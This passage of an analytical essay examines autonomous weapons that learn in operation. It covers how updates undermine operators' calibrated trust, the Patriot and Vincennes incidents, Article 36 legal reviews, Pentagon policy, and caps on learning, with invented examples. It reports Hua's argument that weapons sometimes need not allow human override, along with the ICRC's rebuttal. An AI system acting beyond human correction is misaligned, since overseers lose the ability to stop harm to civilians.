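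People build this knowledge from feedback. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a typical experiment. A person first works alone on a problem, such as diagnosing an illness from its symptoms, then sees an AI's advice and may revise their answer. The person then learns whether the answer and the advice were right, and rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. According to research reviewed in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), people's reliance on a model depends strongly on its accuracy and their history with it, and changes in their trust depend on what they expected as well as what happened.

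Weapon operators rarely find out what the weapon hit. Much of what they know comes from courses, simulators and other crews, and all of it concerns earlier versions of the software. If the classifier has changed since then, the screen may still show the same box around a vehicle with "94% radar vehicle" underneath, giving the operator no reason to suspect that the number has become less reliable.

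### When a more accurate version makes the team worse

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when an update contradicts a user's experience. Online workers inspected simulated products with the help of an AI whose mistakes followed a pattern they could learn. Partway through, an update made the AI more accurate. The teams did better if the update fit the pattern the workers had learned, but if it introduced mistakes on products for which they had learned to trust the AI, the teams did worse even though the AI had improved.

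The measure that captures this is backward compatibility:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 vehicles, and its ten mistakes all involve vehicles under netting. The operator knows this, so he checks every netted vehicle himself and accepts the classifier's other answers. If he catches all ten mistakes, he and the classifier together get all 100 vehicles right. An update then raises the classifier's own score to 94. It corrects nine of the ten old mistakes but introduces five new ones, all on vehicles that the operator does not check. The new version therefore keeps 85 of the old version's 90 correct answers, a compatibility of about 94%. The operator still catches the one remaining mistake under netting but misses the five new ones, so the team's score falls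 from 100 to 95.

He might not notice soon. If he thoroughly checked ten of the vehicles he usually trusts, he would still have a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Whether the update does harm depends on how well the operator caught the old version's mistakes. Let $q$ be the share of mistakes under netting that he catches. The team makes $10(1-q)$ mistakes with the old version and $5+(1-q)$ with the new one. The update increases the team's mistakes if $q$ is above 4/9, or about 44%, and the increase is largest for operators who had best learned the system's weaknesses. If the operator accepts everything, the team's mistakes fall from ten to six.

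Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, for the same reason that it allows forgetting. Bansal and colleagues found that current learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda D$$

Here $L$ is the usual loss, $D$ is the loss on examples that the old version classified correctly, and $\lambda$ sets how much those examples count. A higher $\lambda$ preserves more of the old behaviour but can reduce accuracy. The less accurate version may still be the better one to work with. In the invented example, this could be true of a second possible update that corrected only three old mistakes and added one new one.

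| Version | Correct without the operator | Compatibility with the old version | Correct with an operator who catches every mistake under netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | | 100 |
| More accurate update | 94 | 94% | 95 |
| More compatible update | 92 | 99% | 99 |

Engineers at a base can calculate compatibility because they have labelled test images. A weapon that learns in flight would have to carry such a set to do the same, as the US Navy's carrier-deck prototype does. It would also have to compare each new version with the one the operator trained on, rather than only with the previous version, because small changes add up. Suppose each update loses 0.5% of the original version's remaining correct cases, and later updates never restore them. After 100 updates, only 61% of those cases would be left.

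An operator's knowledge can also become outdated when engineers replace a control or display. The destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. According to a Navy review cited in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators used to the older equipment.

### Can people tell whether an update has helped?

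In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied a related question but did not repeat the 2019 experiment. Their 280 participants watched a software agent move around a small grid, where it had to collect some coloured balls, leave others alone and avoid lava, and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then offered them another agent from a ready-made set, the one that best matched their corrections. They did this five times, and the researchers told them that an update could make the agent worse.

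One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the new version took over automatically. The others saw the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. Some saw both agents on the grid they had just used for their corrections, some on a random grid, and some on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most.

The choice of grid mattered most when the update was harmful. In those cases, participants who saw the familiar grid chose correctly 42.0% of the time, worse than chance, while those who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The familiar grid showed whether the agent had improved on that grid but often did not reveal a decline elsewhere. Participants found the two kinds of demonstration about equally satisfying, so their satisfaction did not indicate how well they could judge the update.

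This study used agents in a toy world and participants who were not experts. The better demonstration also depended on information that a weapon in combat would lack. The researchers had to know both agents' true scores on every grid to find the one with the largest difference. For a classifier, somebody would need labelled images of the objects on which the old and new versions disagree. An army could prepare such a comparison before a mission, but hardly for something a drone had learned ten minutes earlier.

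### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the system gave no warning. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, drawn from the 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn,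 2023).

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

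The cadets had more training in AI than the public, and the researchers suggest that this helped. The experiment could not establish the cause, as the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds and took part three years later. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The most telling result for weapons that learn is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they said testing was still going on. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Listening more to a tested system is sensible in real life, but in this experiment the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the description carried no information about accuracy. An operator may give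 the same extra trust to a weapon that has changed since its test certificate was issued.

None of the cadets worked with a system that changed between decisions. The experiments on updates tested civilians playing games, so nobody can yet quantify how quickly a trained crew would notice that its weapon had changed.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot was a rule-based system and did not learn in operation.

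Patriot has two main modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* that the rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar signals, where those rules were much more likely to cause misidentifications. The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode, but after Patriot was used against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, it came to rely on that mode and reduced its crews' training and experience. A Pentagon science panel quoted by MIT Technology Review found that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software".

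Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew engaged it in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second check before the system fired, so they left it in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. It could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Under this arrangement, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile then turned on its seeker to search for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead.

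The officer could have prevented this by remembering one setting and what it did, without understanding any complicated algorithm. Requiring approval did not give complete protection either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Patriot friendly-fire incidents in which the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

Crews can misunderstand a system even when its rules stay fixed, and a weapon that rewrites its rules gives them another way to misunderstand it. Better training could have corrected much of what the Patriot crews believed, because they used the same system they trained on. With a learning weapon, even an excellent course teaches crews about an earlier version. But we cannot infer from the shootings how much harm learning would add. Crews who trusted Patriot without question had little detailed knowledge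 that an update could make outdated, and such crews might even benefit from a more accurate version, as the netting example shows.

Distrusting the machine would not have been a safe general rule. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

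### Remedies and the seconds available

The easiest remedy is a notice that the software has changed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Tesla handled an update to its driver-assistance software in 2023, after a recall of two million cars. Drivers could read a text summary, but it was easy to ignore, and they didn't have to complete any training or pass a test. An army has fewer people to instruct and can require them to read the notice before a mission. During a mission, notices soon become useless because the crew can't keep up with them. The drone in the earlier storage example would issue 12,000 in 20 minutes.

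Software could instead run a fixed set of reference images through each new version and alert the operator only when a classification changes, for example when tractors with cages start to count as targets. But this works only if the set includes a relevant image and somebody has time to read the alert. If the alert appears as the drone begins its dive, the operator can do little except stop the attack.

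Retraining the crew is more thorough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita suggest that users may have to requalify after a system changes. This is practical when engineers update a frozen model between missions, but it removes part of the advantage of fast updates. If a crew needs a day to learn each new version, weekly updates take up one day in seven, and daily updates leave no time to use the weapon. Hawley doubts that crews get enough practice even on a fixed system. The Army changed its Patriot courses after 2003 and taught crews to question the system's identifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that tests of software upgrades still produced similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script. He also found that soldiers moved on to other jobs before they became really proficient.

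A displayed confidence score is quick to read, but it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the objects scored at 90% are identified correctly. *The Belief Update Gate* cites experiments in which showing confidence helped people trust an AI appropriately but did not guarantee that the people and the AI made better decisions together. Learning can spoil the calibration, as it did in Amar and Lindenbaum's classifiers, whose confidence scores stayed high after the classifiers collapsed. An operator who has learned to step in when the score falls below 80% would then hardly ever do so.

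The last remedy is a veto, which leaves the system free to attack unless a person stops it. If a drone picks out a vehicle 1 km away and flies towards it at 50 metres per second, the operator has 20 seconds to intervene. That is enough time for a single drone if checking the image takes 7 seconds, the shorter limit in the West Point experiment. But if ten drones under the same operator each find a vehicle at the same moment, the operator can check only two of them before the time runs out. With a veto, the other eight attack unchecked. If each attack needed approval, the other eight would have to wait, and some of their targets might escape. If the link is jammed, the operator can neither veto nor approve an attack, but a drone that needs approval will not attack without it.

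These figures are for an operator who is already paying attention. The general in charge of Patriot training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, people who monitor automation for long periods are slower to notice problems and to take over. After the F-18 shooting, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. The board knew by then that the track was false, whereas the officer had seconds to find out and had been taught to trust the system.

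Commanders can take back the decision to fire entirely, but the weapon may then respond too slowly to be useful. After the second shooting, the US Air Force no longer allowed Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of use, though Iraq fortunately fired no more of these missiles.

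### What a supervisor can still do

An operator who no longer knows how a weapon classifies vehicles may still know that friendly aircraft are due back at noon, that refugees are using the eastern road, or that a farmer has been harvesting in the area all week. This knowledge does not depend on the software, so updates do not make it out of date. He can use it to keep the weapon away from a place or to stop an attack without knowing why the weapon chose the target.

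The order in which the operator receives information matters too. If the weapon's answer comes first, he may look only for reasons to agree with it. In the West Point experiment, cadets identified the aircraft before they saw any advice, so they had their own opinion to compare with it. A crew could do the same with a suspected radar if it had a minute to spare.

How much doubt should stop an attack depends on what the weapon is for. If a drone is hunting lorries, stopping it by mistake usually means a lorry gets away. If a battery is defending a town against a salvo of missiles, the same mistake can kill people, and checking each missile may take longer than the crew has. Hawley accepts a high degree of automation in that situation, but he wants crews to build trust gradually, through experience, and separately for each kind of situation. A crew could do this with a weapon that changed once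 a season, but not with one that changed every hour, because it would have no stable behaviour to learn from.

Supervisors can also watch for unusual totals. Suppose intelligence officers expect three radars in a valley, and the weapon reports twelve in its first hour. The operator cannot tell from the total what the weapon has learned, but he has good reason to recall it or return it to the version he trained on. He would get no such warning if the weapon reported three tractors as radars, because the total would match the officers' estimate.

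## Whether the law allows a weapon that changes after approval

Lawyers should decide whether a state may use a new weapon before a crew receives it. For most states, this duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions (the organisation Article 36 is named after this provision). Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

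The article leaves almost everything else to the state, including who carries out the review, what evidence they need and how sure they must be. It binds only parties to the Protocol, and the duty has probably not become part of the customary law that binds every state. The United States is not a party, although its review programme is older than the treaty. Even among the parties, only a handful are known to conduct reviews. The ICRC considers reviews essential for all states, because without them an army cannot be confident that it can fight lawfully with the weapons it has bought.

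### What a reviewer has to foresee

A reviewer assessing a rifle mainly considers whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether a soldier can aim it. Whether the soldier then shoots at a lawful target is a separate matter. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's task, so the reviewer also has to ask whether commanders could use it in keeping with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

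It isn't obvious how well the weapon must perform. Courts and armies have held people to standards such as "reasonable belief" or "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful. A classifier has no beliefs, so somebody must turn these phrases into an acceptable error rate. Some lawyers would accept a trained soldier's error rate, and others want a lower one where possible.

A legal review judges a weapon in its normal or expected use. The ICRC concludes that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable enough for the reviewer to anticipate how it will operate. Reviewers can read the rules of a rule-based weapon, and they can rely on tests of a weapon that stopped learning before the review. If a weapon learns in operation, it may already differ from the approved version an hour after launch.

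### Approving the learning process

Reviewers could try to approve a weapon's learning process along with its first version. They would have to work out what the weapon might encounter, how the learning software would respond, and whether every resulting behaviour would be lawful. This is probably impossible for a large neural network, because there are too many combinations to examine and simulated missions can cover only some of them.

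Lawyers can review a weapon's later versions before approving it if the weapon can learn very little. For example, the invented weapon attacks anything with a heat score above a threshold. If its software cannot move the threshold below 7.5, the version set at 7.5 will accept every object that any other version would. Engineers can therefore test that version, and no other version will wrongly accept more of the same objects. If the lawyers are satisfied with the tested version, they don't need to predict what the weapon will learn.

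A network with millions of adjustable weights has no equivalent setting. An update may make it less likely to select lorries as targets but more likely to select tractors, so no version is the worst in every respect.

### Reviewing again in the field

Because of this difficulty, many lawyers favour further reviews after the weapon enters service. Reviewers would approve the initial version for a limited range of situations, monitor it in use and periodically examine what it had learned.

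States have a good legal basis for treating a changed weapon as a new one. Those that conduct reviews generally count a modified weapon as new if the modification may matter legally. They presumably had in mind changes made by engineers, but there is no obvious reason to exempt changes the software makes itself. The ICRC says explicitly that a state must review a weapon again if machine learning alters how it selects or engages targets.

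Reviewing a weapon after it has changed in use is harder to justify, because Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. That is why it refers to study, development, acquisition and adoption. If a weapon learns something on Monday and lawyers examine it on Friday, the army has used an unreviewed weapon for four days. If the lawyers find the new behaviour unlawful, it may already have harmed people.

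Field reviews can satisfy Article 36 only if each one looks forward. It must cover what the weapon does now and everything it could reasonably learn to do before the next review. In symbols, if $B(t)$ is the set of behaviours the weapon may show at time $t$, and $R_k$ is the set that reviewers found lawful at review $k$, the condition is

$$B(t) \subseteq R_k \quad \text{at every moment between review } k \text{ and review } k+1$$

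As long as the weapon stays within the approved set of behaviours until the next review, the army never uses a behaviour that nobody has reviewed. The reviewers must be confident enough that it will stay there, though they don't need mathematical certainty. If they cannot be, they have to shorten the interval between reviews or restrict the learning.

Suppose, for example, that the heat-score weapon has no built-in floor and the reviewers are satisfied with any threshold down to 7.5. In the worst case, as before, each object it accepts closes a tenth of the gap down to 6, so the threshold falls from 8 to 7.8, 7.62 and then about 7.46. The third update could take the weapon outside the approved range, so its learning would have to stop after two updates until somebody reviewed it again. A weekly review could come too late if the weapon accepted three hot lorries in ten minutes.

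How much a weapon may learn between reviews therefore depends on the legal risk that the learning creates. A system that shoots at moving targets might learn to aim further ahead of them. It then does the same task more efficiently, so it needs no new review unless the change makes unlawful harm more likely. If it learns to fire when targets are close to civilians because it hits more often then, it also becomes more efficient, but it exceeds the risk that the reviewers accepted. Lawyers would then have to reassess whether the army was taking all feasible precautions.

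This reconciles field reviews with the text of Article 36, but it gives up much of the adaptability that made the learning attractive. Reviewers also need access to the weapon in the middle of a war, and if a hundred drones learn separately, they may have to examine a hundred different models.

### Forbidding change after approval

A ban on change after approval would remove the problem of timing. An inspector could compare the software in the weapon, including its thresholds and stored notes, with the approved copy, and any difference would be a violation.

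Article 36 does not itself impose such a ban. It requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be prohibited, and a state might properly approve the weapon whose threshold cannot fall below 7.5. A ban would also rule out learning that protects civilians. William Boothby, a writer on weapons law, considers it acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians more reliably, but not to loosen limits that reflect the law on targeting. For cases in between, he would have testers establish what the weapon could learn and whether every outcome would be lawful.

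Even under a ban on weapons that learn in operation, engineers could retrain a frozen model at base. Lawyers would then have to decide which changes were significant enough to need a new review, as they would for learning weapons. If every new version needed one and each review took ten days, the newest model in service would always be at least ten days old. Ukrainian companies that rush to update their models to recognise repainted trucks would find that delay hard to accept.

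### What makes a change significant

The ICRC would require a new review when a change affects the selection or engagement of targets. The US Department of Defense uses a different test. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, in addition to the legal review. According to DefenseScoop, which quotes the directive, a modified version needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved system and fall outside the earlier approval. A third possible test is whether the change adds to the risk of unlawful harm or creates a new kind of risk.

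The tests give different answers in simple cases.

| What the weapon learns | Does it affect selection or engagement? | Does it fall outside the earlier approval? | Does it add to the legal risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To aim further ahead of moving lorries | Yes | Probably not | Not unless stray shots land nearer to civilians |
| To recognise ambulances and reject more of them | Yes | Probably not | No |
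| To accept vehicles because they are under netting | Yes | Depends on how officials worded the approval | Yes |

The ICRC's test is the easiest to apply, but taken literally it would require a review after almost every update to a target classifier, possibly several times a second. The ICRC could fairly reply that this is a reason not to use such a classifier. The American test depends on how the approval is worded. If officials approved "a system that adapts its target recognition to local conditions", the approval might cover almost anything the system learned.

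The risk test fits the purpose of a review best, but it requires the most judgement. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks five of 90 civilian cars as targets and none of ten tractors. After a day of learning, it marks one of the cars and three of the tractors. Total mistakes have fallen from five to four, so software that monitored the average would report an improvement. But farmers are now at greater risk, because the share of tractors wrongly marked in this sample has risen from zero to three in ten. That should count as a significant change, because the weapon now endangers a kind of civilian object that it did not mark as a target before.

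A change in the weapon during a mission would probably go unnoticed, because the lawyers are elsewhere and the operator's screen may look no different. Researchers have worked on systems that would report their own changes and alert users when a new review might be needed. Such a system could not assess the legal importance of a change without information about the circumstances, for example that the harvest had begun and the valley was full of tractors.

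### National practice

The American directive does not prohibit weapons that learn in operation. It requires two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, and according to Breaking Defense (2023) the deputy secretary of defence can waive either "in cases of urgent military need". Some categories of autonomous weapon are exempt from both reviews. The directive also calls for renewed testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Engineers can easily follow that rule when they install an update, but a drone that learns in flight would have to land and be tested before it attacked anything else, unless earlier tests had covered the change.

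*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that under the previous version of the directive, from 2012, a weapon that could not complete an engagement in line with its operator's intentions was supposed to request human input or stop. But a weapon whose classifier confidently mistook tractors for radars would do neither, because nothing would signal the error.

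The monitoring that would reveal such a change is not guaranteed. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, some at an early stage. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines encourage such monitoring but do not have the force of a department instruction.

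Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any change that an AI tool makes to safety-critical code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction concerns the writing of software, so it would not obviously apply to a weapon that altered its own weights in the field, even though such a change can affect whom the weapon attacks as much as a change to its code can.

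The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force, so the rules described here may have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue an update, which officials would then review every year. The deadline passed by the end of September, but it is unconfirmed whether the new version has been published.

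Policy is generally moving towards more autonomy and faster approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine revised in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, although a Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that generally limits legal reviews to ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. It also tells the services not to repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The department issued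 a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

The safety rule is sensible for a frozen system, because repeating an identical review would reveal little. If a system learns, officials could mistakenly treat its configuration as unchanged because the hardware and version number are the same. The rule works only if they count what the system has learned as part of its configuration and somebody checks whether that has changed.

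Britain's Ministry of Defence, in a 2016 account of its weapon reviews, also counts an existing weapon as "new" if its behaviour has changed in a way that may matter legally. Britain has convened a forum where states can compare their reviews, and Australia and Israel have described their procedures to other states. Such exchanges could help, because states with little experience of reviews may buy weapons from states with a lot of it. A buyer would need to know whether the seller had approved only the weapon as delivered or also behaviour it might learn later.

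### Does constant care require human control?

Even after a weapon passes review, an army's use of it must comply with Article 57 of the same Protocol, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can meet this requirement when using a machine that nobody supervises.

David Akerson argues that he cannot, because the armed force owes the duty and autonomy separates the force from the means of fulfilling it. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes want a human to make a legal judgement on each attack, so that a weapon could not move from one attack to the next on its own. They worry that commanders who approve only a broad operation will know too little about where and when each strike will happen to predict its results.

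Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, reaches the opposite conclusion. She starts from the purpose of the duty, which is to spare civilians. If a learning weapon could do this better without human intervention, she argues, constant care would not require intervention and might even forbid it. She therefore rejects the proposal of another lawyer, Peter Margulies, that people should always be able to override such a weapon. In her example, a weapon chooses a target whose destruction would kill ten civilians, and a supervisor switches to one that looks more obviously lawful but would kill more. (The article says "less than ten", evidently a slip, since the example would then support the supervisor.)

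Instead of requiring human intervention, Hua adopts Alan Schuller's test, which is whether the weapon's compliance with the law of war is reasonably predictable. On this view, a weapon would not be unlawful merely because some of its actions are unpredictable. A commander might not know which lorry it will attack, or what route it will take, but still have good grounds to expect that the lorry will be a military one.

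Hua adds a stricter duty to design the weapon, where feasible, to choose the action most likely to comply with the law, even if several others would be acceptable. She derives this duty from military necessity, which forbids harm beyond what is needed to weaken the enemy. She also wants developers to test learning weapons with different operators, because some may trust a faulty choice and others may stop a sound but surprising one.

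Her strongest point is that the value of supervision has to be judged from evidence. The crew of the Vincennes disregarded a correct identification, while Patriot crews accepted wrong ones. A rule that always favored either the person or the machine would have failed in one of these cases.

But her main technical example does not support learning in operation. AlphaGo Zero played the board game Go against itself during training and found moves that people had overlooked, but its network stayed fixed when it played matches. Go also has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so every practice game gave the program a correct result to learn from. A weapon would need an accurate count of the civilians harmed by each strike, which armies often fail to establish even after an investigation. If the weapon minimised only the civilian deaths that its own camera detected, it might learn to select targets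 inside buildings, where the camera would miss them.

The ICRC also disagrees with Hua about the override. It says users must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, or the weapon must be able to disable itself reliably. Technical features do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions. If an army could feasibly use another weapon that allowed someone to intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require it to choose that weapon. Instructions given before an attack are not enough either, because the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

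This disagreement would matter less if there were evidence that a particular weapon harmed fewer civilians without an override than with one, but none exists for a weapon that learns in operation. Even with such evidence, Hua's standard would require the army to show before launch that the weapon would predictably comply with the law after learning. She concludes that human control may be most meaningful during design, testing and verification, when engineers can still decide what the weapon will be able to change.

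## Technical limits on what, when and how far a weapon may learn

If human control matters most at the design stage, as Hua concludes, it matters greatly which parts of a weapon engineers allow to change. Armies already limit how they use autonomous weapons. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) recommend restricting the types of target, the task, the duration and the area, and giving users a way to switch the weapon off. They also suggest having people supervise such weapons and using them only where there are no civilians. These measures limit the damage a learning weapon can do. A drone that may search one valley for one hour, for example, has less opportunity to act on something it has learned wrongly. But the measures do not stop it from learning the wrong thing, which engineers can prevent only by restricting the learning itself.

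### Which functions may learn

One option is to let a drone learn to hold its course in a crosswind, or to filter jamming out of a signal, while everything that identifies, selects and engages targets stays frozen. The sensor data $x$ then pass through a filter $g$ before they reach the classifier $f$:

$$y = f(g(x;\phi);\theta)$$

The filter's parameters $\phi$ may change and the classifier's parameters $\theta$ may not.

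Fixing the classifier gives limited protection, because changes to the filter that supplies its input can still change what the weapon attacks. The invented weapon, for example, could have a fixed threshold and attack anything with a heat score above 8. Because its heat sensor reads low in cold weather, the software learns to multiply every score by a correction factor. If that factor grows from 1 to 1.05, a civilian lorry that used to score 7.7 scores about 8.1, and the weapon attacks it. An inspector who examined only the classifier would miss the change, because the classifier would still be the version that the lawyers approved.

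Much depends on what the filter learns from. If it compares the sensor's readings with a metal plate of known temperature inside the drone, it learns from a true value, and engineers can work out how large its errors might be. If it adjusts itself until the classifier becomes more confident, it learns from the classifier's own guesses, and the weapon is in effect learning what to attack.

Learning in a drone's navigation software can change who is at risk even if its target classifier is frozen. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of civilian vehicles as targets. On a quiet route where the drone passes 20 civilian vehicles an hour, it will make about one mistake every five hours. If the navigation software learns to follow a busy road because there is more to attack there, and the drone passes 200 civilian vehicles an hour, it will make about two mistakes every hour. Engineers could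 prevent this by not rewarding the navigation software for the number of targets it finds, and commanders could exclude the busy road from the mission area.

To check whether the separation holds, testers have to run recordings through the whole chain with the learning parts at the extremes of their permitted range. This is easy for a single correction factor. If the factor can't exceed 1.02, an object needs an original score above $8/1.02 \approx 7.84$ to become a target, so the lorry at 7.7 can't become one, but a lorry at 7.9 could. If the filter is a neural network, it may have far too many settings to test. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering and attack commands has no separate functions to lock.

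### When it may learn

A weapon that learns only before deployment stays fixed in operation. If it learns between missions, people can test and approve each version, as engineers can when they retrain drone models at base. A weapon that learns during a mission adapts fastest but leaves people the least time for checks.

A navy can change a weapon's behaviour quickly without any learning. According to Feldman and colleagues, a review board of officers and senior enlisted crew studies the coming mission before each deployment of an American warship with the Aegis combat system. The board prepares behaviour "packages" that the captain can activate when needed. Engineers could similarly prepare frozen classifiers, one for snow, one for dust and one for vehicles under netting, and a crew could train on all of them in advance. If each version needs 3,000 trials without a failure, five versions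 need 15,000, which is a lot of work but a known amount. However, nobody can prepare a version for something they haven't thought of, such as a supply truck painted with zebra stripes.

Suppose software, rather than the captain, picks the package based on what the camera records. The weapon would then be learning in operation, at least if the choice persists, because encountering snow would change how it treats later objects. But it could only switch between five versions, all of which had passed their tests, so the timing of the learning would matter much less than its narrow range.

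A drone could also learn in flight without being allowed to attack on the basis of untested lessons. It could update a copy of its model that controls nothing until the drone has landed and people have approved the copy. This would not help the current mission, although it may save engineers time afterwards. Alternatively, the drone could learn for the first 20 minutes, over its own side's territory, and then lock its model before crossing the front. Its behaviour would be fixed before it could attack anyone, and engineers could test the locked model if their link to the drone held. The drone might adapt well to the day's light and weather, but it would probably learn nothing about the enemy's new camouflage, because it would see none over its own side's territory.

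### How far it may go

A cap on how far the threshold may move can stop one mistake from leading to others. Without a cap, the weapon accepted the three civilian lorries that scored 8.2, 7.9 and 7.7, in that order, because each mistake lowered its threshold enough for it to make the next. If the threshold must stay within 0.05 of its approved value of 8, the weapon still accepts the lorry at 8.2, as a frozen weapon would. The update would then lower the threshold to 7.82, but the cap stops it at 7.95, so the weapon rejects the other two lorries.

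It also rejects a real enemy vehicle whose score has dropped to 7.8 because the crew has shielded the engine. Without the cap, the weapon would have attacked this vehicle, because its threshold would have fallen to 7.49 after it accepted the three lorries. No setting of the cap would block the harmful change and allow the useful one. In both cases, the software lowers the threshold because it has accepted objects cooler than its usual targets, and it has no independent information about what those objects were.

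How far the cap should let the threshold fall depends on which vehicles score in the range it opens up. Suppose 300 civilian vehicles score below 8, with 30 of them spread evenly between 7.5 and 7.95. Suppose also that 100 enemy vehicles with shielded engines have scores spread evenly between 7.5 and 8.5. The table gives the results if the threshold falls as far as each cap allows.

| Largest permitted change | Lowest threshold | Civilian vehicles wrongly accepted | Enemy vehicles found |
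|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 0 of 300 | 50 of 100 |
| 0.05 | 7.95 | 0 of 300 | 55 of 100 |
| 0.2 | 7.80 | 10 of 300 | 70 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 7.50 | 30 of 300 | 100 of 100 |

In this example, a weapon with a cap of 0.05 is safe but nearly useless, while one with a cap of 0.5 finds every enemy vehicle but puts a tenth of the civilian ones at risk. Engineers can calculate the table, but they can't decide which row is acceptable. They also have to guess the values in the last column, because they set the cap before the enemy has changed anything.

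A cap can be asymmetrical. If the threshold may rise but never fall below 8, learning can only make the weapon more selective. After the weapon accepted a target that scored 12.5, the threshold would rise to 8.25 and the weapon would reject the lorry that scored 8.2. An enemy could light hot decoy fires until the threshold rose above the scores of his real vehicles. This would mostly harm the attacker if the weapon were a drone that attacks lorries, but a threshold that only rises could be disastrous for a battery that defends a town against missiles.

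Engineers have to measure any capped change from the approved version, not the latest one. A rule that allowed a change of 0.05 per update, with no limit on the total, would let the threshold reach 7.5 after ten updates.

With neural networks, it is much harder to say what a cap achieves. In the toy classifier that learned to associate netting with radars, the market stall started with a raw score of −0.8 and needed to reach 0 to count as a radar vehicle. If neither of the two weights could move by more than 0.5, the stall's raw score could rise by at most

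$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

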